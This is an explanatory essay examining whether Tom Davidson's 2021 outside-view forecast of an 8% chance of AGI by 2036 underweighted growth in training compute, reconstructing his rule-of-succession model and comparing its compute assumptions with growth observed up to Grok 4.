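# Did the 2021 outside-view forecasts of AGI give too little weight to growth in training compute?

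## What an outside-view forecast of AGI is, and three ways it can underweight compute

An outside-view forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) estimates its arrival date from general facts, such as how long people have been trying, how long comparable projects took, and how fast the effort is growing. It doesn't consider how close today's systems are to AGI. One such forecast, Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (March 2021), put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted the estimate for its work on risks from advanced AI. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* is a shorter, less mathematical account.

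Davidson chose the year 2036 so that readers could compare his estimate with one from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at more than 10%.

### The terms

Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Either a single program or a collection of narrower ones working together would qualify. A system that excelled in only some fields would not, nor would one that matched every expert but cost ten times the expert's wage.

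The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Someone who takes the inside view of AGI maps out the steps that remain and estimates how long each will take. A report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors, takes roughly this approach. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when somebody could afford it. Davidson explains the outside view with a thought experiment. Suppose you had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and whether anyone had built AGI yet. In 2021, what probability could you reasonably give to AGI being developed by a given date?

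The yearly message includes growth in computing power, so Davidson's outside view does too. It doesn't include results such as a chess program, a chatbot or a proof of a theorem, however much computing power went into producing them.

A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at some evidence and expects to revise afterwards. Whether a probability counts as a prior depends on which evidence is meant. Davidson's figure already takes account of the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020, so it is a "posterior" with respect to that failure, but it is still a prior with respect to everything the person in isolation has not heard.

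Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP here is a total, and is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed given on a chip's data sheet. The largest training run Davidson could draw on was the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million.

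Because the numbers are so large, it helps to count growth in factors of ten, so a thousandfold rise is three factors of ten. If the most expensive training run costs ten times as much as before, and a dollar buys a hundred times as many operations, training compute has grown by one plus two, or three, factors of ten. Any forecast of training compute therefore combines a forecast of budgets with a forecast of prices.

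### The rule of succession

Davidson starts from a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the rising of the sun. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and you want to estimate how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% after only two mornings, which is far too confident.

Laplace got around the problem by treating each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. At the outset, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 counts as equally likely, and each sunrise then shifts belief towards the higher values. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is one half before the first sunrise, two thirds after one, and three quarters after two. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends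 in AI, gives a way to remember this formula, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations and then take the fraction of trials that were successes.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), Laplace took recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again. He meant the formula only for someone who doesn't know what governs days and seasons, and added at once that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who does.

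The same rule works for a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Most people date the field of AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and it keeps falling with each further year without AGI.

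To get the chance of AGI at some point in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, multiply the chances that each year fails and subtract the result from one:

65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of sixteen more failures is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. In general, after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1).

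The product in Davidson's full report ends in 81/82, a misprint that would add a seventeenth year. The shorter account gives the correct product. Epoch AI did the same calculation a year later, so it counts 65 failures and gets 1/67 for 2022.

Davidson did not believe the 20%. The rule starts at one half before any failures, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within the first year of research and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects succeed far less often than that. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson kept the method but started from a much lower chance, which he took from comparable projects. That lower start and an upward adjustment for fast growth in researchers and compute gave the 8%.

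The 20% does not depend on compute. The plain rule counts each year as one trial, whether training runs grow a thousandfold that year or stay the same size. Davidson's version gives growth in compute some weight, and the argument is over whether that was enough.

### The dispute

Davidson adjusted for two inputs that were growing unusually fast, though the adjustments now look modest, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Training compute then grew well beyond what the forecast had assumed, and AI systems became far more capable. This suggests that the forecast gave compute too little weight, but it isn't conclusive, because 2036 is still ten years off and an 8% chance is compatible with either outcome. The forecast also deliberately left out the capabilities of AI systems, and hindsight may make the growth in compute look more predictable than it was.

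People in this debate also sometimes conflate different forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) describes a 2025 report card in which John Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had underestimated yearly growth in "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. But the Davidson model that Crox graded is a later one, so his finding doesn't automatically apply to the 2021 prior.

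### Three meanings of "underweighted"

The word "underweighted" can refer to at least three different complaints, as an everyday example shows. On Thursday, a café owner decides how many iced coffees to prepare for Saturday. The owner usually makes 40 cups, plus 4 for every degree above 20°C. The forecast high is 25°C, so the owner prepares 60, but on Saturday customers ask for 120.

Saturday may have been much hotter than forecast, in which case the rule may be good and the owner needs a better weather service. Or it may have been 25°C, as forecast, but each extra degree brings in 16 customers rather than the 4 the rule assumes, so the owner has to change the rule. Or the temperature and the rule may both have been fine, but the owner needed to read the posters that had been up all week for Saturday's street festival outside.

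A forecast usually misses for more than one reason. If it was 35°C on Saturday, the old rule would give 100 cups, so the bad temperature forecast would explain 40 of the 60 missing cups. The other 20 could be due to the rule or the festival. The owner can't tell which from one Saturday's sales and would have to look at other hot days when there was no festival. If every weather service on Thursday forecast 25°C for Saturday, the owner wasn't foolish to use that number, even though it was wrong.

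The same three possibilities apply to the forecast of AGI.

**The forecast of compute was too low.** To turn growth in compute into a probability of AGI, Davidson had to estimate how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2036 and how far the price of computation would fall. If those estimates were too low, better ones would correct the error, which implies nothing about how hard AGI is to build.

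**The probability responded too weakly to compute.** In the compute part of Davidson's model, every 1% increase in the largest training run counts as one more trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The 8% forecast combines this part with others that don't use compute. A critic could accept all of Davidson's compute numbers and still object that a thousandfold increase should raise the probability much more. Correcting the numbers would not answer this objection, because it concerns the rule for counting trials or the weight that rule gets in the combined forecast.

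**The framework leaves out relevant evidence.** It ignores how good current systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson calls this a key limitation and grants that some people will consider this evidence the most important there is. To include it, one can start from the prior and update on what the systems can do, much as Laplace's bettor should update after learning some astronomy. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence lowered the probability of AGI, at least in the near term, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

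Whether leaving evidence out was an error depends on whether the 8% is read as a prior, which was meant to be incomplete, or as somebody's actual degree of belief, which would then be missing important evidence. Davidson labels the 8% "all-things-considered" in the tables but warns in the text that the framework does not attempt an all-things-considered probability. In the tables, the phrase refers to a weighted average of the approaches within the framework, not to a judgment based on all the evidence.

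### Telling the errors apart

Forecasters have a standard way to separate bad inputs from a bad model. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* distinguishes an *ex ante* forecast, which uses only what was available beforehand, from an *ex post* forecast, which uses the same model with the input values that later occurred. If the ex post forecast is much better, the inputs were the problem. The comparison is fair only if the model stays fixed. For example, if a rule predicts Saturday's sales from the temperature, the ex post forecast uses Saturday's actual temperature without adjusting the rule to fit Saturday's sales.

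In a real case from climate science, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections made since the 1970s with observed warming. The best-known is James Hansen's from 1988, whose middle scenario overstated later warming by about 54%. Much of the excess came from the scenario's assumptions about future greenhouse gases, particularly methane and halocarbons. The amount of warming the model produced for a given radiative forcing from those gases was consistent with observations. Of the 17 projections examined, 10 matched the observed warming directly, and 14 did after the study adjusted for wrong inputs.

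They also found errors that cancelled out. Several 1970s models responded rather strongly to carbon dioxide but left out the other gases, and their temperature projections were about right. An accurate result doesn't prove that the parts of a model were sound, and this applies to a forecast of 8% as much as to a temperature projection.

The comparison with AGI is limited because climate scientists can test a model's response against decades of temperatures, whereas AGI by 2036 is a single event. Rerunning the 2021 model with actual compute growth can show how much the low inputs lowered the probability. But there are no past cases of AGI to show how strongly the probability should respond to compute growth, so that judgment has to rest on argument and other kinds of evidence.

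A check that keeps the three complaints apart therefore goes in this order:

1. Rebuild the 2021 forecast from its inputs until the arithmetic gives 8%. Otherwise nobody can tell what a change in compute would do to it.
2. Measure how fast training compute and the number of researchers grew after 2020, in the units that Davidson used. For compute this means the largest single training run. Total computing capacity and "effective compute" are different quantities.
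3. Run the model again with the growth that occurred, and leave its other settings alone.
4. Ask what a careful forecaster could have known about future compute in March 2021, since a wrong input is only a mistake if better information was to be had.
5. Examine the evidence of AI capabilities that the prior excluded, and decide how far it should move the estimate and in which direction.
6. Score the 8% as far as anyone can before 2036, and compare it with the rival forecasts that were available at the time.

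## How the 2021 report built its 8% from years, researchers and compute

The plain rule's 20% depends on an implausible 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, so Davidson started from a much lower chance. He also repeated the calculation with other units of effort, under which a fast-growing field completes more trials per year than a slow-growing one, and averaged the results.

Other people had already applied Laplace's rule to AGI. Fallenstein and Mennen used it in 2013 as one argument for a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail, over AGI's arrival date. In the version closest to Laplace's rule, a project that has failed so far has a 50% chance of succeeding by the time it has lasted twice as long. That may be reasonable after sixty years of failure, but after one year it implies a 50% chance of success in the second, the same fault Davidson finds in the plain rule. The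 philosopher Toby Ord also wrote an article on the rule, still unpublished in 2021, in which he put annual growth in the number of AI researchers at 3% to 12%.

### A starting chance of 1 in 300

The first-trial probability is the chance that someone in 1956 should have given to AGI arriving in the first year of research. It affects the forecast more than any other setting. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past projects or events that resemble AGI in some respect.

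He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that researchers in an established scientific field are trying to build and believe possible. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. The shorter account includes some quick ones, such as the atomic bomb, which physicists had built by 1945 even though they didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930. Because the list leaves out failures, he discounts it and supposes that a field like AI has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century. That corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50% chance within fifty years, gives 1/50. He thinks a first-trial probability below 1/3000, which corresponds to about a 3% chance within a century, would be hard to justify.

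Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson counts two in ten thousand years, farming and the Industrial Revolution, but technology now advances far faster than it did for most of that time. If the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the chance for a modern year is between 1/40 and 1/130. AGI is only one of the transformations that might come next, so its yearly chance should be lower, and the full report caps it at 1/130.

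Scientists in 2020 were also trying to build other world-changing technologies. Anyone who gives AGI a decent chance because a scientific field is working on it should, by the same reasoning, give those technologies a decent chance too, but the total must not imply far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. Davidson uses this constraint to derive a ceiling of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions, but puts little trust in the exact numbers.

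The reference class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year. But Davidson gives this class the least weight because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a conjecture.

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine the four classes. If he has to name a single number, he picks about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

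### The working formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's one imaginary success (his "virtual success") but raises the number of imaginary failures from one to 299, so the success rate before any research is 1 in 300. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(300 + n). By the end of 2020 it was 1/364.

Over several trials nearly everything cancels, as it does with the plain rule, and what remains is short enough to use by hand:

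chance = new trials / (1/first-trial probability − 1 + all trials to the end date)

The years 2021 to 2036 add 16 trials, bringing the total since 1957 to 80. A first-trial probability of 1/300 adds 300 − 1 = 299 to the denominator, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 80), or 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/2, the same formula gives 16/(1 + 80), or 20%, as the plain rule does.

The denominator includes the 16 future trials as well as the 64 failures up to 2020, because each future trial that fails lowers the chance for the next. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is a third of one percent. Epoch AI's explainer gives it as 4%, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036. Putting 4% into the formula as the first-trial probability would raise that chance to 15%.

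The forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability. It is 8.9% at 1/100, 1.5% at 1/1000 and about 0.5% at 1/3000. The 64 years of failure affect it much less. If AI research had begun at the end of 2020, the formula would give 16/(299 + 16), or 5.1%. The whole history of the field therefore lowers the forecast by only about one percentage point, because someone who started out expecting AGI to take centuries learns little from six decades without it.

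The formula also fixes the plain rule's dependence on an arbitrary unit. Suppose a trial is a month instead of a year. To keep the same 25% chance in the first century, the 299 imaginary failures must become 299 × 12 = 3,588. There are now 192 new trials and 960 in all, and 192/(3,588 + 960) is again 4.2%. Only the ratios matter, as long as the first-trial probability is changed to match the unit. This will be useful with compute, which is simplest to count in factors of ten.

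Davidson also varied the number of virtual successes and the start-time, and neither changes the forecast much at 1/300. As failures accumulate, the estimate falls twice as fast with half a virtual success as with one, so the forecast drops from 4.2% to 3.6%. (The short formula holds only for one virtual success.) Counting failures only from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computers that matched a human brain, gives 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but that treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years, and the forecast rises to 3.1%.

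### Counting research effort

A calendar year is a crude unit because it counts the same whether thousands of people work on AI that year or a few dozen. In Davidson's researcher rule, a trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

He uses percentages because of a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new progress easier (φ above zero) or harder (φ below zero). During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, yet technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which can only happen if φ is less than 1. Solving the equation gives a level of technology proportional to the total research ever done, raised to the power 1/(1 − φ).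 If φ is 0.5, for example, the power is 2, and 1% more total research brings about 2% more technology, however large the field is.

Davidson adds his own assumption that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in total research does too. He uses percentages because he thinks nobody knows how much effort AGI needs, even to within a factor of ten, and they spread the probability across that wide range. Giving every researcher-year the same chance would concentrate the probability in a few particular decades.

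The rule still needs a first-trial probability. The figure of 1/300 per year was meant for a typical research field, so Davidson asks how fast a typical field grows. The number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he treats 4.3% growth as one year of trials in a typical field. For AI, his sources' estimates of annual growth range from 3% to 21%. He uses 11% because he prefers the *AI Index 2019*, an annual survey of the field, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

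Growth compounds, so one year of 11% growth counts as log(1.11)/log(1.043), or about 2.48, ordinary years of 4.3% growth. The sixteen years to 2036 therefore contain 39.7 trials, and the eighty years from 1957 contain 198.3. The formula gives 39.7/(299 + 198.3), or 8%. The shorter account instead divides 11 by 4, which is a fair approximation, but Davidson misprints the result, 2.75, as 3.75.

Counting two and a half times as many trials a year only doubles the forecast, because the higher rate also applies to the years before 2020. It raises the number of failed trials by 2020 from 64 to about 159. Under all of these rules, growth before 2020 lowers the forecast, and only growth after 2020 raises it.

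The forecast also depends on treating 4.3% as the typical growth rate. Some individual fields have grown at around 8.6%, and if that were the standard, AI's 11% would be less unusual and the forecast would be 5.1%.

### Four ways of counting compute

Davidson bases the compute rules on the largest training run. He would rather have used all the compute that goes into AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

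The report starts its count at the amount of compute that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest training run had risen by 6.7 orders of magnitude, from the assumed $1 to $4.6 million for GPT-3. The compute used in the largest run had therefore grown by about 17.7 orders of magnitude.

For the years to 2036 he supposes that the price will fall a further hundredfold, a figure he takes from a draft of Cotra's report. For spending he uses a low case and a high case, and later a third case in between. The $100 billion comes from the high end of Cotra's tentative forecasts, and he calls the $100 million conservative. Combining price and spending gives the largest training run that each case implies:

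| Costliest run by 2036 | Growth in spending (factors of ten) | Growth in compute, 2020–2036 (factors of ten) | Largest run in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| $1 billion | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| $100 billion | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

On the web page, both main tables of compute results are headed "$100 million", but the second should say "$100 billion". The text above the second table describes the $100 billion case, and the formula reproduces the table's numbers only with that amount.

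Davidson then has to decide how much compute growth is worth one ordinary year of research. He does this in four ways.

**Anchoring to research.** OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half doublings. If total AI researcher-years grew at 11% a year, they doubled once in that period. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, which Davidson rounds to five. An ordinary year of research then equals a 23% rise in compute, and a tenfold rise in compute equals about eleven ordinary years.

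With spending of $100 million, the formula gives 36.5 new trials divided by 299 + 193 + 36.5, or 6.9%. With $100 billion, it gives 12%. (Davidson's table has 7% and 13%.) Under this rule, a thousandfold increase in training compute counts for about as much as 33 years of work in a typical research field. Someone who thinks the forecast responded too weakly to compute could start by disputing how the rule converts compute into research, which rests on one image test. If a doubling of compute counted as much as a doubling of research, the two forecasts would be 13% and 22%. If it took ten doublings of compute to match one of research, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

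**Lifetime learning.** A child's brain becomes generally intelligent by learning, and perhaps an AI system could do so with a similar amount of computation. Joe Carlsmith, another of Davidson's colleagues, estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has used about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty. The lifetime rule gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run uses that much computation.

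With one virtual success, the probability of AGI reaches 50% when the real failures equal the virtual ones. Since 10²⁴ FLOP is 18.2 factors of ten above the 1956 starting point, 18.2 replaces 299 in the formula. For $100 million the result is 3.3/(18.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), a little over 8% and close to Davidson's 8.9%. His figure for $100 billion is 16%. GPT-3 had already come within a factor of about three of 10²⁴ FLOP, so this rule implied a nearly 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2020.

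Evolution also produced general intelligence, but it used far more computation. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in our ancestry used 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the evolution rule gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time training compute reaches that level. The rule has a late start-time of about 10²¹ FLOP, because Davidson supposes that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to fix its bugs. Failures with less compute than that don't count.

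There are twenty factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, and GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of them. For $100 million the formula gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%, and for $100 billion it gives 22%. This rule gives higher probabilities than the lifetime rule, even though it requires much more compute, because its start-time excludes nearly all of the failures since 1956.

The last method uses a log-uniform distribution instead of the rule of succession. It keeps the same two endpoints and spreads an 80% chance evenly across the twenty factors of ten between them, 4% for each, with the other 20% beyond 10⁴¹. By 2020 about 2.7 factors of ten had passed without AGI, which leaves 89% of the probability. Another 3.3 factors of ten at 4% each, divided by 0.89, gives 15%. For $100 billion the result is 29%.

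The log-uniform method is the only one of the four in which failure makes the next tenfold increase in compute more likely to produce AGI. It assumes that AGI probably lies somewhere within a known range of compute, so each failure leaves less of that range to search. The rule of succession instead treats each failure as evidence that AGI is harder to develop than it seemed.

| Compute rule | $100 million | $100 billion |
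|---|---|---|
| Anchored to research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime learning | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weights the four rules equally and the two spending cases equally, and arrives at 15%.

The biological rules fit awkwardly into an outside view. Davidson admits that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, and his appendix lists estimates of the compute required for AGI among the evidence that the framework leaves out. He kept the rules because they gave broadly similar answers to the research anchor and so seemed to support it, but the final calculation shows that they did more than support it.

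### From the separate rules to 8%

The three central estimates are 4% from calendar years, 8% from researchers and 15% from compute, and their plain average is 9%. Davidson's final calculation uses a single spending assumption of $1 billion, drops the log-uniform method, and gives unequal weights to the other three compute rules. It doesn't use the 15% as an input or average the three central estimates.

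These details are in an appendix, so the 8% is hard to rebuild from the main text alone. The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft, began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered, so that readers have to search for them.

The starting weights are 30% for calendar years, 30% for researchers, 5% for compute anchored to research, 10% for lifetime learning, 15% for evolution, and 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. Davidson set them by intuition. He then adjusted them because nobody had built AGI by 2020.

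A rule that made AGI likely by 2020 should lose weight because AGI didn't arrive by then. The adjustment multiplies each rule's starting weight by the chance that the rule gave to no AGI by 2020, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The same reasoning applies to a button that makes a noise on either 80% of presses or only 1%, as decided by a coin toss. If you press it once and hear nothing, the chance that you have the 80% button falls from 50% to about 17%, because silence was much more likely with the 1% button.

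Here is the whole calculation, done by hand with the formula and Davidson's inputs:

| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Adjusted weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32.6% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researchers | 30% | 65% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, research anchor | 5% | 61% | 4.0% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 0.7 |
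| Compute, evolution | 15% | 89% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 2.8 |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13.2% | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **100%** | | **7.4** |

Davidson's table of final results gives 7.5%, a footnote gives 7.3%, and the summary rounds to 8%. The differences don't matter, and he says he doesn't think anything beyond the first significant figure is meaningful. The inputs reproduce the forecast, which is important because anyone can then change one of them and see how the result changes.

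The last column shows that the compute rules supply more than half of the answer, 3.9 points out of 7.4, though they begin with only 30% of the weight. The evolution rule alone supplies 2.8 points. Together, the evolution and lifetime rules supply nearly half of this outside-view forecast, and both rely on estimates of computation in brains. Compute therefore had a substantial role in the 2021 report's forecast. But the log-uniform method, which responds most strongly to compute growth, has no weight in the final figure, and 72% of the adjusted weight is on calendar years, researchers and impossibility, which do not change as training runs grow.

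The range of 1% to 18% comes from changing several inputs together in the same direction. For the low end, Davidson assumes a first-trial probability of 1/1000, half a virtual success, slower growth in researchers, a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and no compute rules. For the high end, he assumes a first-trial probability of 1/100, puts 40% of the weight on compute with $100 billion of spending, and starts most of the rules late. He considers both combinations quite extreme. Changing one minor setting at a time has little effect on the central estimate. Using half a virtual success lowers it from 7.3% to 6.6%, and starting the calendar and researcher rules in 2000 raises it to 7.4%.

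The forecast also goes down as time passes without AGI. When Davidson assumed nobody would build it before the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

### Is AI research a series of trials?

Unlike the chance of heads on repeated coin tosses, the chance of AGI changes from year to year, because researchers build on earlier results. It was practically zero in 1957 and should have risen as the necessary pieces came together. A breakthrough would raise it suddenly, and a government ban would lower it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer was willing to accept a series of trials as a rough model, but saw no sense in a clear-cut "first trial" whose probability affects all the later ones, and called it "not even 'semi-informative'" but "useless".

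In the model, the trials are independent only for someone who knows the true chance of success. A forecaster doesn't know it and learns a little from each failure, so the estimate falls from 1/300 to 1/364. Critics have reason to attack a different assumption, that the true chance stays the same from one trial to the next.

Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic. His longest discussion of it is in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report. He also offers three answers in the report itself.

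One is to start the count later, in 1966, for someone who thinks that AI had no chance in its first ten years. The calendar forecast then becomes 16/(299 + 70), or 4.3%. Davidson concedes that this is only a rough fix, since the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped in 1966.

His second answer is to compare the simple model with a more realistic one. He supposes that AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty, and sets the inputs so that the chance of finishing all of them within a century is still 25%. With two achievements, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. The chance is much lower in the early years, as critics say it should be, but this moves probability into later decades, including the one he is forecasting. When the achievements must come in a fixed order, the yearly chance also comes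 within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years.

This works only because the models include the fact that at least one achievement is still missing, but not how many are. Suppose a forecaster knew that three independent achievements remained, and gave each the plain rule's 20% chance of being reached by 2036. The chance of reaching all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So the objection is strong for anyone who can judge how much work is left, but weak for the isolated person Davidson has in mind.

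The third answer is to do without trials and read the model as a curve that shows how likely AGI is to require each amount of time, research or compute. Davidson argues that any other sensible curve with the same starting chance and the same response to failure would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. This is convincing for calendar years. If the forecaster learned nothing from failures, the result would rise only from 4.2% to 5.2%, because a curve that stretches over centuries is almost flat over any sixteen years.

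The argument is less convincing for compute. The largest training run was due to grow by several factors of ten between 2020 and 2036, passing the halfway point under the lifetime rule. A curve that concentrated probability around the brain's use of computation would give a very different forecast for 2036. Davidson says his argument fails if another model makes AGI unusually likely or unlikely in that period, but he thinks nobody starting from deep uncertainty could reasonably single the period out. He also admits that the argument isn't conclusive. Even the factor of two he allows is large for this dispute, since it would change 8% to 4% or 16%.

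## How fast training compute and research effort grew after 2020

We can compare the growth implied by Davidson's spending assumptions with the growth since 2020, although we can't yet check what the most expensive training run of 2036 will cost.

Davidson considered three cases, in which a training run in 2036 costs $100 million, $1 billion or $100 billion. At the prices he expected for that year, those amounts would buy 6.5 × 10²⁶, 6.5 × 10²⁷ and 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run would use about two million times as much compute as GPT-3's training did, but that requires compute to grow by a factor of only 2.5 a year from 2020 to 2036.

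The last two columns of this table show when training runs would have reached the size of those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 if they had grown steadily from GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Costliest run by 2036 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Year runs reach GPT-4's size | Year runs reach Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2029 | 2035 |
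| $1 billion | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2027 | 2032 |
| $100 billion | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 2025 | 2028 |
| **What happened** | | **4.3 times** | **2023** | **2025** |

Davidson gave only end points, so the steady paths are a simplification. Compute could have risen quickly for a few years, levelled off, and still ended at his $1 billion level. GPT-4 came nearly two years ahead of the steepest path, but that alone didn't refute any of the end points. Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with the $100 million case, because in 2025 it used about three quarters of the compute that case allowed for 2036.

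### The record up to Grok 4

Epoch AI, which keeps the main database of training runs, found in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. It found similar rates for the ten largest models at any given time, for large language models, and for the biggest models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3. At the lower rate, the largest run would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out, and at the higher rate 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months later, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

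As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest language models had grown about 5-fold per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). The largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years and one month earlier, which works out to growth of 4.3-fold per year. This 1,700-fold increase is about 3.2 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the 3.3 that Davidson's lowest case allowed for the whole period to 2036.

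These numbers are mostly estimates, because companies keep training compute secret from competitors. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, marks whether a developer reported each figure or Epoch AI estimated it from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they run at 35% of that speed for 100 days.

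When a developer reveals too little about its hardware, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method is weaker because a company with unusually good algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it did. It also makes the estimate of an input depend on capabilities, which Davidson's outside view excludes.

Errors of this kind don't change the result of the comparison up to 2025. Even if Grok 4 used only half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, training compute still grew by a factor of 3.7 a year after GPT-3, much faster than in Davidson's steepest path.

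### More chips, longer runs and better hardware

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated the growth in each for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, compared with a direct estimate of 4.2 for the same period. The two differ mainly because some models lack data on one factor or another. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, by perhaps 10% a year, but only 22 models have usable figures.

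Faster chips usually cost more, so a gain in chip speed isn't an equal gain in computation per dollar. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold over sixteen years, which means a dollar buys 1.33 times as much each year. Epoch AI measures 1.35, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47, so the assumption was good. If the measured rate holds until 2036, a dollar will buy about 120 times as much computation as in 2020, although the interval allows anything from 36 to 475 times.

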